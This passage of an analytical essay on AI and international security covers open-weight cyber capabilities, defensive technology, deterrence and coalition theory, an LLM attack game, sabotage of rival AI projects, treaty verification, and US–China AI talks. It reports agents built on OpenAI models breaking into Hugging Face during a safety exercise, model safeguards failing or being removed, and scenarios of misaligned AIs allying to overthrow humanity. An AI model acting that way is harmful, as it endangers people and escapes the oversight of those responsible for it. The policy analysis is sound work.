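The participants' experience also suggests that the models gave modest help. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, and the models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials. But these were mid-2025 models, now several generations old. The trial also did not test whether AI helps trained biologists, who may need help with only one or two steps.

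In cyberattacks, AI can do more of the work itself. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how soon capabilities spread from a few companies to anyone with suitable hardware. It found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

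The shorter estimate comes from 70 tasks that each test a particular skill, on which the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. The longer estimate comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. The main simulation has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the longer estimate as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than tasks, and the simulations lack active defenders. A run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed model it matched.

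AISI does not assume that open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and a US government centre, found that Kimi K3, a newer model, was still well below the latest closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not block attacks. Kimi K3's lag does not show that the gap has widened, because a gap of 4 to 7 months would also leave a July model behind closed models released in April.

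Once developers release a model's weights, they cannot withdraw the model or monitor its use, and users can often remove its safeguards. Nielsen cites a 2023 study in which researchers spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open language model to make it far more helpful with dangerous biology. A delay of a few months therefore gives defenders a chance to prepare, but it does not keep the number of capable actors small.

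### Building defences first

Defenders can use that time to make attacks less likely to succeed, whoever attempts them, through measures such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, called this approach d/acc in 2023. The "d" stands for defensive and also for decentralised, because he wants protection that does not put one authority in charge of everyone. The approach overlaps with Bostrom's older principle of differential technological development, which is to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones.

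Nielsen compares it to fire safety. Societies protect themselves with safer materials, building codes, alarms and fire brigades, rather than by trying to make matches that can't burn houses down. He cites an estimate that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire protection as of 2014. That is over $900 per person, more than six times the price Bostrom imagined for watching everyone. People will evidently pay a great deal for protection when they understand the danger.

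In the example with ten thousand actors, a defence that stopped 90% of attacks would raise the chance of surviving a century from almost nothing to 37%. One that stopped 99% would raise it to 90%. But each tenfold increase in the number of capable actors would cancel a tenfold reduction in the share of attacks that succeed. Defences therefore have to keep improving, and some may improve with greater investment, as in the earlier models of software flaws.

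Bostrom warns that protective technology may be much harder to develop than the weapon it must stop, or attackers may keep the advantage even when all technology is fully developed. Nielsen adds that new threats can spread as fast as technology does, while defences often have to wait for institutions to adopt them. Companies make aircraft safe because they lose customers after crashes, but they have less reason to prevent harm to third parties. Beneficial research can also help attackers, since learning how a virus evades the immune system helps people design weapons as well as gene therapies.

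Defence can even increase the danger between states. During the Cold War, hardened silos could protect a state's missiles for retaliation after an attack. But enough protected missiles could also threaten to destroy the other side's arsenal in a first strike, giving that side a reason to launch before it lost its missiles.

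## Deterrence, coalitions and the number of powers

When no authority stands above the powers, a victim of attack can rely only on its own strength, its allies, or the attacker's fear of retaliation. How well these protect it depends partly on how many powers there are and how strong each one is.

### Two powers or many

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) that two powers are safer than several, and he explained the mechanism more fully in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988). When there are only two powers, each knows who its rival is and cannot hope that someone else will deal with a threat. President Truman could not dismiss North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 as a quarrel in a faraway country, the way Neville Chamberlain had dismissed the Czechoslovak crisis. Among several powers, an ambitious one may hope that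 the others will not unite in time, as the German chancellor Bethmann Hollweg did before the First World War and Hitler did before the Second.

A power that hardly needs its allies is also less likely to be drawn into their wars. In 1914, Germany followed Austria-Hungary into war because losing its only major ally would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. In 1956, the United States opposed the British and French attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal. It could do so safely because Britain and France depended on it far more than it depended on them.

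Waltz (2000) adds that having more powers makes it harder to judge their relative strength and whether coalitions will hold together. Five powers can form two opposing sides in 15 ways, compared with only one way for two powers. Fearon identifies misjudged strength as one cause of war.

But Waltz also says that each of two powers easily sees the other's loss as its own gain. In the terms used here, that pushes both regard weights towards −1 and narrows the range of deals they both prefer to war, so two powers may respond to each other promptly and still find it hard to agree.

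Deutsch and Singer, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, also published in 1964, argued that having more powers makes the system more stable. By stability they meant that no state becomes dominant, most states survive and no large war breaks out. With more powers, each has more partners, and a rival on one issue may be an ally on another. Each also has less attention for any single rival, so quarrels and arms races are less likely to escalate.

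The number of pairs that might fight also rises, so the argument depends on how steeply the risk of war falls as attention falls. In the table, every power divides its attention equally among its rivals, and the expected number of wars is 1 when there are two powers.

| Powers | Pairs | Attention to each rival | Wars, if risk is proportional to attention | Wars, if risk is proportional to attention squared |
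|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 45 | 11% | 5 | 0.56 |

Even in the fourth column, the average share of the world at war stays the same, because a war between two of ten equal powers involves only a fifth of the world's strength. The share would be higher if alliances drew in the other powers, as they did in 1914.

History cannot settle whether a world with two great powers is more peaceful than one with several. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly between 1945 and 1991, but that is a single case, and nuclear weapons appeared at the same time as the two-power world. Europe's several great powers also went 43 years without fighting one another, from 1871 to 1914. Whether the Cold War was free of great-power war depends on how "great power" is defined, since American and Chinese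 troops fought in Korea and some people would count China as a great power by then.

### Language models in a security game

Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* reports a more controlled test, in which copies of a language model choose each round whether to attack or do nothing. The game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The best outcome for an agent is to attack alone, followed by no one attacking, then mutual attack, and finally doing nothing and being attacked. A game lasts at most ten rounds, but the agents know this in only one of the four versions. Four models played each version 20 times, for 320 games in all. The table shows how many games ended in an attack.

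| Model | Two agents | Three agents | Two agents with messages | Two agents who know the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 30% | 100% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 42.5% | 100% |

A third agent adds another chance that someone will attack, even if nobody behaves differently. If copies of the same model choose independently, this alone would raise the chance that at least one attacks from 65% to about 71%. The other ten points of the increase come from changed behaviour, as the share of agents that attacked rose from 49% to 62%.

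Knowing which round is last is dangerous because nobody has a future to protect in that round. Everyone attacks then, which leaves nothing to protect in the round before it, and so on back to the start. In the version with a known end, 60 of the 80 games ended in the first round. Messages helped because agents could promise restraint or suggest rules. One GPT-5 agent proposed that each side give one round's warning before attacking.

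We can learn very little about real powers from this experiment. The models are several generations old, and some may have been repeating textbook arguments about games like this one. Waltz disagrees with Deutsch and Singer about alliances and aid to victims, but neither is possible in the three-agent game because an attack has no particular target. Adding the third agent raised the overall attack rate by 16 points, but the choice of model made a bigger difference. In the two-agent game, GPT-5 almost always attacked and Sonnet never did, which suggests that the players' identities may matter more than their number.

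### When a coalition needs you

Suppose any coalition with more than half of all resources can defeat everyone else. In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1986) assume that leaders want more resources but put their country's survival first. In their theory, an actor is safe if it could join some losing coalition and make it a winning one.

| Shares | Who is safe | Reason |
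|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 30 | Everyone | Nobody wins alone, but any two win together |
| 60, 20, 20 | Only the largest | It wins alone, and the other two lose even together |
| 40, 40, 15, 5 | Everyone except the smallest | Adding it raises no losing coalition above 45 |

In the last row, the actor with 15 is as useful an ally as either actor with 40, since any two of these three win together. A small share doesn't by itself make an actor unsafe. If the shares were 49, 49 and 2, all three would be safe, because either large actor could win by allying with the small one.

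An actor that is useful as an ally can also avoid attack by giving up some of its resources. Suppose A has 40 units and B and C have 30 each, and A and B threaten C. C can give A 10 units, which leaves them with 50, 30 and 20. A is then exactly as strong as B and C together, so neither side can beat the other. B will not help A gain any more, because A could then take everything. A joint attack therefore could not safely have given A more than 50, so A has no reason to refuse C's offer. Wagner (1986) reports in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* that Niou and Powell each independently pointed out this kind of transfer to him. The actor with 5 in the last row cannot do this, because even giving up everything would raise another actor only to 45.

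C survives but loses a third of its resources. In a later book, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose therefore separate system stability, in which no state risks losing its sovereignty, from resource stability, in which shares change only because some economies do better than others. The 40-30-30 world has only system stability until C's transfer gives it resource stability as well.

In Wagner's model, systems of two to five actors can be stable, and three is in one sense the most stable number. The more stable peaceful distributions are unequal. Wagner also finds that states may become less secure if they get better at making binding agreements. In the example, B would normally refuse a deal that gave A 55 units and B 45, since A could then attack B. If A could bind itself never to attack B, A and B would both gain by destroying C, and C's offer of 10 units would no longer be enough to stop them. Binding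 promises can prevent a war between two actors, but they can also help two actors combine against a third. This is a serious worry about AI systems that can make commitments more easily than states can.

Distrust between two actors doesn't always protect the third. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, study three members of an authoritarian regime who share its spoils, and find that two may join forces even though they expect to turn on each other later. Suppose three actors each have a third of the resources, and each side's chance of winning a fight is proportional to the square of its resources. Two of them together then have an 80% chance of beating the third. If they afterwards fight each other at even odds for everything, each has a 40% chance of ending up with all of it. On average, that is worth more than the one-third share each has now, unless the fighting destroys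 too much.

Niou and Ordeshook's result in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990) requires resources to be perfectly divisible and to measure military strength exactly. They compare this world to the frictionless planes of introductory physics, and claim only that a balance of power protects every state in at least one such world. Real coalitions also have to agree on who pays for a war and reach the victim in time.

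### How growth changes who is safe

Unequal growth can make an actor safe or expendable even if it behaves as before. Suppose the first actor in the 40-40-15-5 world grows one percentage point a year faster than the other three.

| Year | Shares | Who is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40, 40, 15, 5 | Everyone except the smallest |
| 30 | 47.4, 35.1, 13.2, 4.4 | Everyone |
| 50 | 52.4, 31.8, 11.9, 4.0 | Only the largest |

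The smallest actor's share falls throughout, but it becomes safe after about 22 years, when the leader can first win with its help. About 18 years later, the leader's share passes one half and it no longer needs an ally. Until then, the other three actors can still defeat the leader together, which gives them a motive for preventive war. If the growth gap were ten percentage points, as an uneven spread of advanced AI might produce, the smallest actor would be safe for less than two years.

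### How values limit coalitions

An actor that relies on a coalition for protection is safe only if that coalition can form. Suppose the two smaller actors in the 40-30-30 world hate each other so much that neither will help the other. The largest can then attack either one without having to fight both, even though neither has become weaker.

Actors that share goals can also endanger those outside the group, so shared values make everyone safer only if everyone holds them. If the two smaller actors share all their goals, they behave like one actor with 60 units, and the largest becomes expendable. AI systems could make this more common, since developers can give many of them exactly the same goal. Power might look evenly divided among a dozen separately owned AI systems even if some of them form a dominant bloc.

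Actors with more moderate differences can still form alliances. The United States and Britain fought alongside the Soviet Union against Germany because they feared Germany more than they disliked communism. Such an alliance may end once the threat is gone, as this one did.

### Deterrence by retaliation

So far, we have assumed that an actor with more than half of all resources can defeat everyone else. If attackers need twice the defenders' strength to win, the largest actor in the 60-20-20 world can beat either of the others alone but not both together, so the two smaller actors can protect each other. With nuclear weapons, even a state that would certainly lose a war may be able to destroy the winner's cities.

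Suppose two powers hold 50 units each. One can destroy the other in a surprise attack and gain 40 units. If the victim retaliates, the attacker gains nothing and loses its 50. An attacker indifferent to the victim's losses holds back if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 44%, since 40 × 56% is about the same as 50 × 44%. If the attacker gives those losses the regard weight *w*, the threshold becomes (40 − 50*w*)/90.

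| Attacker's regard weight | Chance of retaliation needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| *w* = 0.5 | 17% |
| *w* = 0 | 44% |
| *w* = −0.5 | 72% |
| *w* = −1 | No chance is high enough |

A fully opposed attacker counts the victim's loss of 50 as a gain of 50, so even certain retaliation only reduces its net gain to zero.

A victim will retaliate only if its weapons survive, it knows who attacked, and it is willing to strike back when doing so can no longer save it. If each condition has a 90% chance of being met, the chance of retaliation is about 73%. If the chance of identifying the attacker falls to 50%, the chance of retaliation falls to about 41%, and an attacker who was indifferent between attacking and not attacking is no longer deterred.

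If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each missile, the chance that at least one survives is 40% with ten missiles and over 99% with a hundred. But if better sensors raised the attacker's success rate to 99.9%, the chance that at least one of a hundred survives would fall to about 10%. A single breakthrough, such as a way to track every submarine, could expose all the missiles at once.

Attributing an attack can be harder when there are more powers. A country with only one enemy knows whom to blame for a missile attack, but in a world of ten powers it may not know who launched a cyberattack or released a virus. A third power might even secretly attack one of two rivals in the hope that they will destroy each other.

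Waltz thought that deterrence could survive the spread of nuclear weapons. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review of his work in The National Interest, reports his claims that the bomb makes any state more cautious, especially a weak one, and that Iraq would be more careful with nuclear weapons than without them. He also expected that if deterrence failed, a few well-chosen nuclear strikes would bring rapid de-escalation. It is plausible that most leaders become more cautious when a mistake could destroy their country. But for deterrence to last, caution has to hold in every nuclear state and every crisis, and as the previous section showed, small yearly risks add up. Caution also does little to prevent accidents or theft.

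Deterrence fails against an actor that wants destruction, because retaliation destroys nothing it wants to keep and may further its aim. It may also be impossible to retaliate against a small group with no territory. Defence and prevention can still work against such actors.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a similar standoff over AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state that builds superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so they expect rivals to disable the project instead of waiting. States that know their projects would be attacked should hold back. The attacks could range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and missile strikes.

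Under MAIM, a state has to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds, on the basis of a forecast, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that has already happened. This makes MAIM more like preventive war. Its advantage is that it can work against a rival that does not fear punishment, because wrecking a data centre stops a malevolent owner as effectively as a cautious one.

One criticism is that rivals may not notice the danger in time. Supporters can answer that frontier training needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and that spies need to provide only a rough warning. But satellite images can't show whether a data centre is using a better training method, and companies can keep their best models unreleased.

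Red lines are also unclear. AI research advances in many small steps rather than in definite events like a missile launch, so two states may disagree about which step is intolerable. States could agree on thresholds, perhaps like the ones OpenAI has proposed for companies, but they would need a common way to measure capability. If each state sets its own threshold and keeps it secret, a state can cross a rival's threshold without knowing it.

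*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that sabotage could lead to military escalation. It adds that if developers make their projects very resistant to sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes will be left, which would be dangerously unstable. To see why, suppose a state would lose 100 units if a rival's project succeeded, and an attack would certainly prevent that. If the state would lose 5 units by using sabotage, sabotage is worthwhile whenever the project's chance of success is above 5%. If only a missile strike would work, and the state would lose 40 units because of likely retaliation, the chance has to be above 40%. States that can use sabotage with little loss will therefore attack many projects that would have failed anyway. Hardening projects makes attacks rarer, but each one may start a war, and a project with a 35% chance of success goes ahead unhindered.

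Supporters might reply that a race without MAIM would be no safer. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, achieving it is like reaching the known last round in the language-model game, since nobody can punish the winner afterwards. Rivals would have the same reason to attack without MAIM, perhaps with less warning. *Against racing to AGI* itself does not count MAIM as racing, because mutual sabotage slows both sides down.

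However, slowing a project is easier than stopping it. If rivals sabotage a project once every six months and each attack delays it by two months, the project takes 50% longer but still finishes. Rivals could deter a determined state only if they kept finding new ways to sabotage its project as it closed off the old ones.

Having more powers could weaken MAIM as a deterrent or make unnecessary attacks more likely. Each power might leave it to the others to attack and bear the losses, as Waltz feared would happen in a multipolar world. Or the most alarmed government might decide for all of them, as in the unilateralist's curse. With five powers, one government's mistaken estimate would then be enough to start a conflict.

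The argument for MAIM is therefore more convincing as a prediction that frightened states will attack one another's AI projects than as a plan for lasting peace. MAIM could keep the peace only if a state that stayed below the line could prove it and its rivals then left it alone.

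## Treaties, world government and the case for keeping power divided

Fear of retaliation may stop powers from attacking one another, but it leaves them competing in every other way. Assadi worries that this competition could take the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen, and names three conditions that could each prevent this in principle: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, and a strong advantage for defenders. If only these conditions could prevent such an outcome, its probability is at least as high as the probability that all three are missing.

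Suppose someone assigns a 70% chance to each of three things: no world government forms, powers without one fail to coordinate, and defenders then have no strong advantage. The chance of an unchosen future is at least 0.7³, or about 34%. For this minimum to fall below 1% with three equal chances, each would have to be about 21% or lower. Assadi concludes that only someone very confident about how the future will go can rule out an unchosen one.

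### How each condition could work and fail

A world government would have a monopoly on the legitimate use of force, so it could ban a practice that almost everyone dislikes but that gives its users an advantage, such as copying digital workers without limit. Nobody would fall behind their competitors by obeying the ban.

States might form such a government voluntarily. Countries already regulate some things, such as human cloning, in similar ways without a common ruler. But today's global institutions have little power to compel anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are building weapons.

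A world government could also come from conquest, if one country's economy grew much faster than the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% today to 95%. That would be a larger change than Britain's, since a country starting at 15% would reach about 75% if it grew by the same factor relative to everyone else. Even 95% might not be enough to conquer countries with nuclear weapons, although a country that alone had a missile shield could do it with a much smaller share.

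A world government might also not last. Even one that ruled for a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can still support life.

Separate powers can sometimes coordinate without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved along by one each day, and enforced the rules themselves. Similarly, states agreed to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

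Such agreements are harder to keep when cheating is profitable and difficult to detect. Technology could help by giving leaders better advice about the consequences of their choices, or reliable lie detectors that let them prove their intentions. It could also make deception easier, and Assadi thinks nobody should be very confident about which effect will be stronger.

If defenders have a large enough advantage, a group can ignore its competitors and needs no agreement with them. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life while farming spread across the continents, because farmers could not reach them until ships improved. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will permanently separate groups of galaxies, but until then a group that wants to live differently may have to compete. Strong defences also protect rulers who mistreat their own people, since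 outsiders cannot intervene.

### Unification by treaty

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether powers that remain divided after advanced AI arrives could unite by treaty. If they did, they could avoid wars, settle space without a wasteful race, delay dangerous inventions and be sure of a share of the future.

Large gains do not guarantee a treaty, because the parties must agree on how to divide them and trust one another to comply. Bostrom discusses one solution, an enforcement agency that could itself be a superintelligent AI. If no signatory could defy this agency, the parties would have created a singleton, even if the treaty left most decisions to them.

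### Verification and self-enforcing agreements

A treaty can be self-enforcing if countries would lose more by cheating than they would gain. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues for climate treaties in which each country deposits a large sum in advance and loses it if it breaks the rules. Suppose a state would gain 20 units by cheating and keep them even if inspectors caught it, and the lost deposit would go to neither side. To deter that state, its expected loss from forfeiting the deposit must be more than 20 units.

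| Chance of detection | Deposit needed to deter an indifferent state | Deposit needed if the state is fully opposed and cheating also costs its rival 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 44 |
| 50% | 40 | 80 |
| 10% | 200 | 400 |

Better inspection therefore makes agreements possible between states that could not otherwise afford the deposits. But no deposit can deter a state that expects cheating to give it a decisive strategic advantage, because it could then take the money back.

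Inspection can also reveal too much. For instance, the evidence the United States would need to prove that its nuclear forces could survive an attack might also make them easier to attack. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a claim without revealing anything else, might help. Nuclear inspectors could use an "information barrier", a device that measures a warhead and displays only "yes" or "no".

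The 2015 Underhanded C Contest showed how a state might cheat an information barrier used to verify warheads. Programmers had to write software for the barrier that looked honest to expert reviewers but accepted fakes. The winning program changed how much data the device compared, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A state could use this trick to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. A stricter programming language might have prevented that trick, but the two sides could still misunderstand what their shared software does.

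The same problem affects "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement. Better AI would help reviewers find hidden flaws, but it would also help cheats hide them, and a cheat may need only one flaw that the reviewers miss. Sharing code would also not establish what an AI intends, as long as neural networks remain so hard to interpret.

### Whether world politics leads to unity

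*The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) argues that several leading theories of international relations predict some form of global government within a century or two. It defines a "world system of governance" as institutions that greatly reduce the risk of war between states, use authority that states accept as legitimate to settle disputes, and make cooperation much easier. Such a system could be anything from a voluntary union of states to a centralised world state.

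One argument for world government comes from realism, the theory that states put security first because no authority protects them. Nuclear weapons allow even small states to destroy large ones, so states may become safer by submitting to a common power. In 1947, the political theorist James Burnham predicted that nuclear weapons would either destroy civilisation or lead to a world empire.

Another comes from constructivism, which holds that shared ideas such as honour shape what states do. The constructivist Alexander Wendt thinks people and states want others to recognise them as equals, sometimes more than they want security. He argues that unequal recognition is unstable, because those who lack it keep struggling for it and those at the top get little satisfaction from the respect of people they look down on. States eventually want an enforceable right to recognition, which only a world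 state can guarantee. Wendt guesses that a world state will take about 200 years to form.

Jebari and Adler ask whether the risk of human extinction will eventually fall. They cite Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If that risk stayed the same each century, the chance of such a catastrophe within 1,000 years would be 84%. They expect a world system of governance to reduce the risk by preventing wars and arms races between great powers, and by freeing some of the $2.4 trillion the world spent on armed forces in 2023.

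This seems to explain well why unity might help, but it is a weak reason to expect unity. Burnham's prediction is almost 80 years old, and neither outcome has happened. The theories are also not independent evidence, since Wendt relies partly on the realist argument about nuclear weapons. His mechanism might also fail for AI systems, because a powerful AI that did not care about recognition would have no reason to grant it to others.

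### How one AI project could become a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how a world government could form without a treaty or a plan of conquest. If developers can control AGI at all, whoever runs the first project to build it decides whose instructions it will follow. If AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. The project could then give power back, for example by releasing its models, but nobody could force it to.

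This is more likely if progress is fast, continues for a long time and does not depend on outsiders such as chip makers. It also depends on who runs the project:

- A company is least likely to become a world government, because its own government can monitor it and seize control.
- A single government faces no such authority, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips unless it gives them access to its models.
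- A coalition of governments would be harder to pressure, because it would be stronger, have fewer rivals and could include the whole chip supply chain.

Forethought still prefers a coalition, because its members could resist any one government that tried to become a dictator. But the coalition best protected against a dictator inside it may also be the hardest for outsiders to stop.

MacAskill and Hadshar would limit control to democracies. They argue that moving from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while extending the vote to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only another 80. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. These are reasons to think a coalition of democracies would represent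 many moral views, but it would still exclude billions of people.

Each member would have a fixed number of votes, weighted so that small countries do not have far more votes per person than large ones. With one vote per person, a country could take over by creating digital citizens. If its population began at 1% of the total and doubled every year while the others stayed the same, it would have a majority in seven years. Fixed votes prevent this, but they could become very unfair as populations change.

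The arrangement would also be temporary. A binding agreement would require members to renegotiate it after a set number of years, giving them time to think, with help from AI, before choosing a permanent system. Countries outside the project would receive major benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty, so they would have less reason to steal its models or attack it.

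This design's weak point is its promises. If the project gains a decisive advantage, nobody can make it renegotiate or respect anyone's borders, which is an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem. MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that the design's features become more attractive if the first AGI project might become a world government, not that the design is best overall.

### The case against unity

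A world government could become a tyranny that nobody can escape or overthrow. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks a global totalitarian state could be much more stable than earlier dictatorships. There would be no freer society to give its rulers doubts, and they could let the economy stagnate without falling behind a rival. Stagnation might help them, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only changes that threaten the regime. If medicine could prevent ageing, the same ruler might stay in power indefinitely.

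Even a popular world government could make a mistake permanent. A world government that had locked in the moral views of 1700 might have protected slavery forever. In a divided world, some societies can reject a practice while others keep it, and people can compare the results.

A single government is also a single point of failure. Suppose ten governments each have an independent 10% chance of failing badly. If the future is lost only when all ten fail, the chance of losing it is one in 10 billion, compared with 10% under a single government. But if any one failure can destroy everyone, as with an engineered pandemic, the chance is 65%. Dividing power is therefore much safer if societies can survive one another's failures, but much more dangerous otherwise. As destructive technology spreads, more failures may be capable of destroying everyone, which strengthens the case for a common authority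 over that technology but not over everything else.

### One AI or many

A similar question arises if AI systems hold the power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it will be friendly, whereas if many survive, about a tenth of them will be. They think people would be more likely to survive in the second case, either with the help of the friendly AIs or as part of a wider coalition.

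How much better depends on how many allies people need. The table gives our calculation of the chance that enough AIs are aligned, if each independently has a 10% chance of being aligned.

| Number of AIs | If at least 5% must be aligned | If at least 20% must be aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 0.2% |

With many AIs, the aligned share will almost certainly be close to a tenth. People are then nearly certain to be safe if a twentieth is enough, but very unlikely to be safe if they need a fifth. A small group of allies could be enough if larger powers need their help, as in the earlier balance-of-power examples.

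The case for keeping power divided also depends on how people value resources. If friendly AIs controlled a tenth of the world's resources and used them for humanity, that could easily be enough for people to survive and live well. But for someone with linear preferences, who values twice the resources twice as much, a guaranteed tenth is no better than a 10% chance of everything. For that person, dividing power is better only if the gains from trade exceed the losses from threats and wars.

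A shared flaw would weaken the case for many AIs. If developers all use the same methods, their AIs might all be aligned or all be misaligned, and a hundred AIs would be no safer than one. If the AIs are equally likely to share the same fate or to be independent, the 98% in the table falls to 54%. Systems from the same developer can fail together. In an incident described in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise.

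War among the AIs could also kill people who take no part in it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if such wars were likely to continue, a single gamble on one AI might be safer. Suppose humanity starts with the 98% chance of safety that the table gives for a hundred AIs, but each year brings a 1% chance of a war that humanity does not survive. After about 230 years, its chance of survival is below the 10% it would have had with one AI, assuming an aligned ruler would have kept people safe permanently. At 0.1% a year, this takes about 2,300 years. A divided world may therefore need to make war much less likely early on.

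Dividing power may also do little for people who have no power and no allies. Suppose one AI wants only paperclips, another only staples and a third only thumbtacks. If they divide the universe, people who value none of these things are no better off than if the paperclip maker had taken everything. It isn't clear why competition among the three would produce anything people value.

Dividing power among many AIs can still help while people hold some of it. An AI that needs nine equal partners to overthrow humanity can expect only about a tenth of the gains, so it has less reason to try. People who still own resources can also trade with the AIs or choose between rival protectors. So the case for many AIs is much stronger when people keep a share of power themselves than when they rely on division alone.

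### Authorities with narrow powers

A world that needs common rules for a few dangers may not need a common government to decide everything else. A narrow authority could ban aggression and technologies that might destroy civilisation, while leaving separate actors to choose their own laws, cultures and goals.

Legally secure borders would let these actors trade without fear of conquest, giving them some of the protection they would have if defense had a strong advantage over attack. But peaceful competition would continue, so groups that grew more slowly would still lose influence, and companies could still make human workers unnecessary.

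The main danger is that an authority strong enough to stop the most powerful actor could rule everyone. Jebari and Adler describe an alternative by the realist Daniel Deudney, who opposes concentrating weapons in a world state. He would divide control over weapons of mass destruction and require several authorities to agree before anyone could use them. States would still have a deterrent under this arrangement.

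The number of approvals required affects which mistakes are most likely. Suppose five independent authorities each have a 10% chance of approving an abuse of power and a 10% chance of refusing to act in a real emergency.

| Approvals needed | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that necessary action fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all five parties to approve makes sense for launching nuclear weapons, because a wrongful launch could be far worse than a missed one. Requiring only three approvals might be better for stopping an engineered pandemic. As with AIs, requiring several approvals provides much less protection if the same pressure or deception can influence all five parties.

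A narrow authority would also need clear limits on what it can inspect and ban. These limits are harder to set for AI than for nuclear weapons, because the same chips and software can be used for medical research or cyberattacks. An authority that inspected every data centre to prevent a catastrophe would also learn a great deal about people's other activities.

### Talks between the United States and China

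The two leading AI powers have agreed to talk but have not created any authority of this kind. According to UDN's report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, they held their first AI dialogue in the United States in September 2026, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington later that month ended without a formal AI agreement.

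The U.S. and Chinese governments did announce a continuing dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and Beijing uses "AI".

An incident channel could prevent a war that neither side wants. For example, an AI agent might accidentally attack a foreign hospital's computers, and the victim might think the attack was deliberate. But each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would need to agree on which incidents to share. Experts interviewed by VOA expected the talks to produce a notification system, not joint control of AI. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official,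 said September's limited results might be close to the most that current relations allow.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This would go further than the agreement between Xi and President Biden in November 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks included the new agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its account, China said that AI should stay under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out.

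Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or could approve a whole operation and leave the rest to AI. If faster decisions win battles, each side has a reason to reduce the human role to a formality, and its rival would find this very hard to detect.

The governments are also still racing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). After the meeting, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and moderate safety rules, but repeated that whoever wins the AI race wins (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He has also said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of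 AI.

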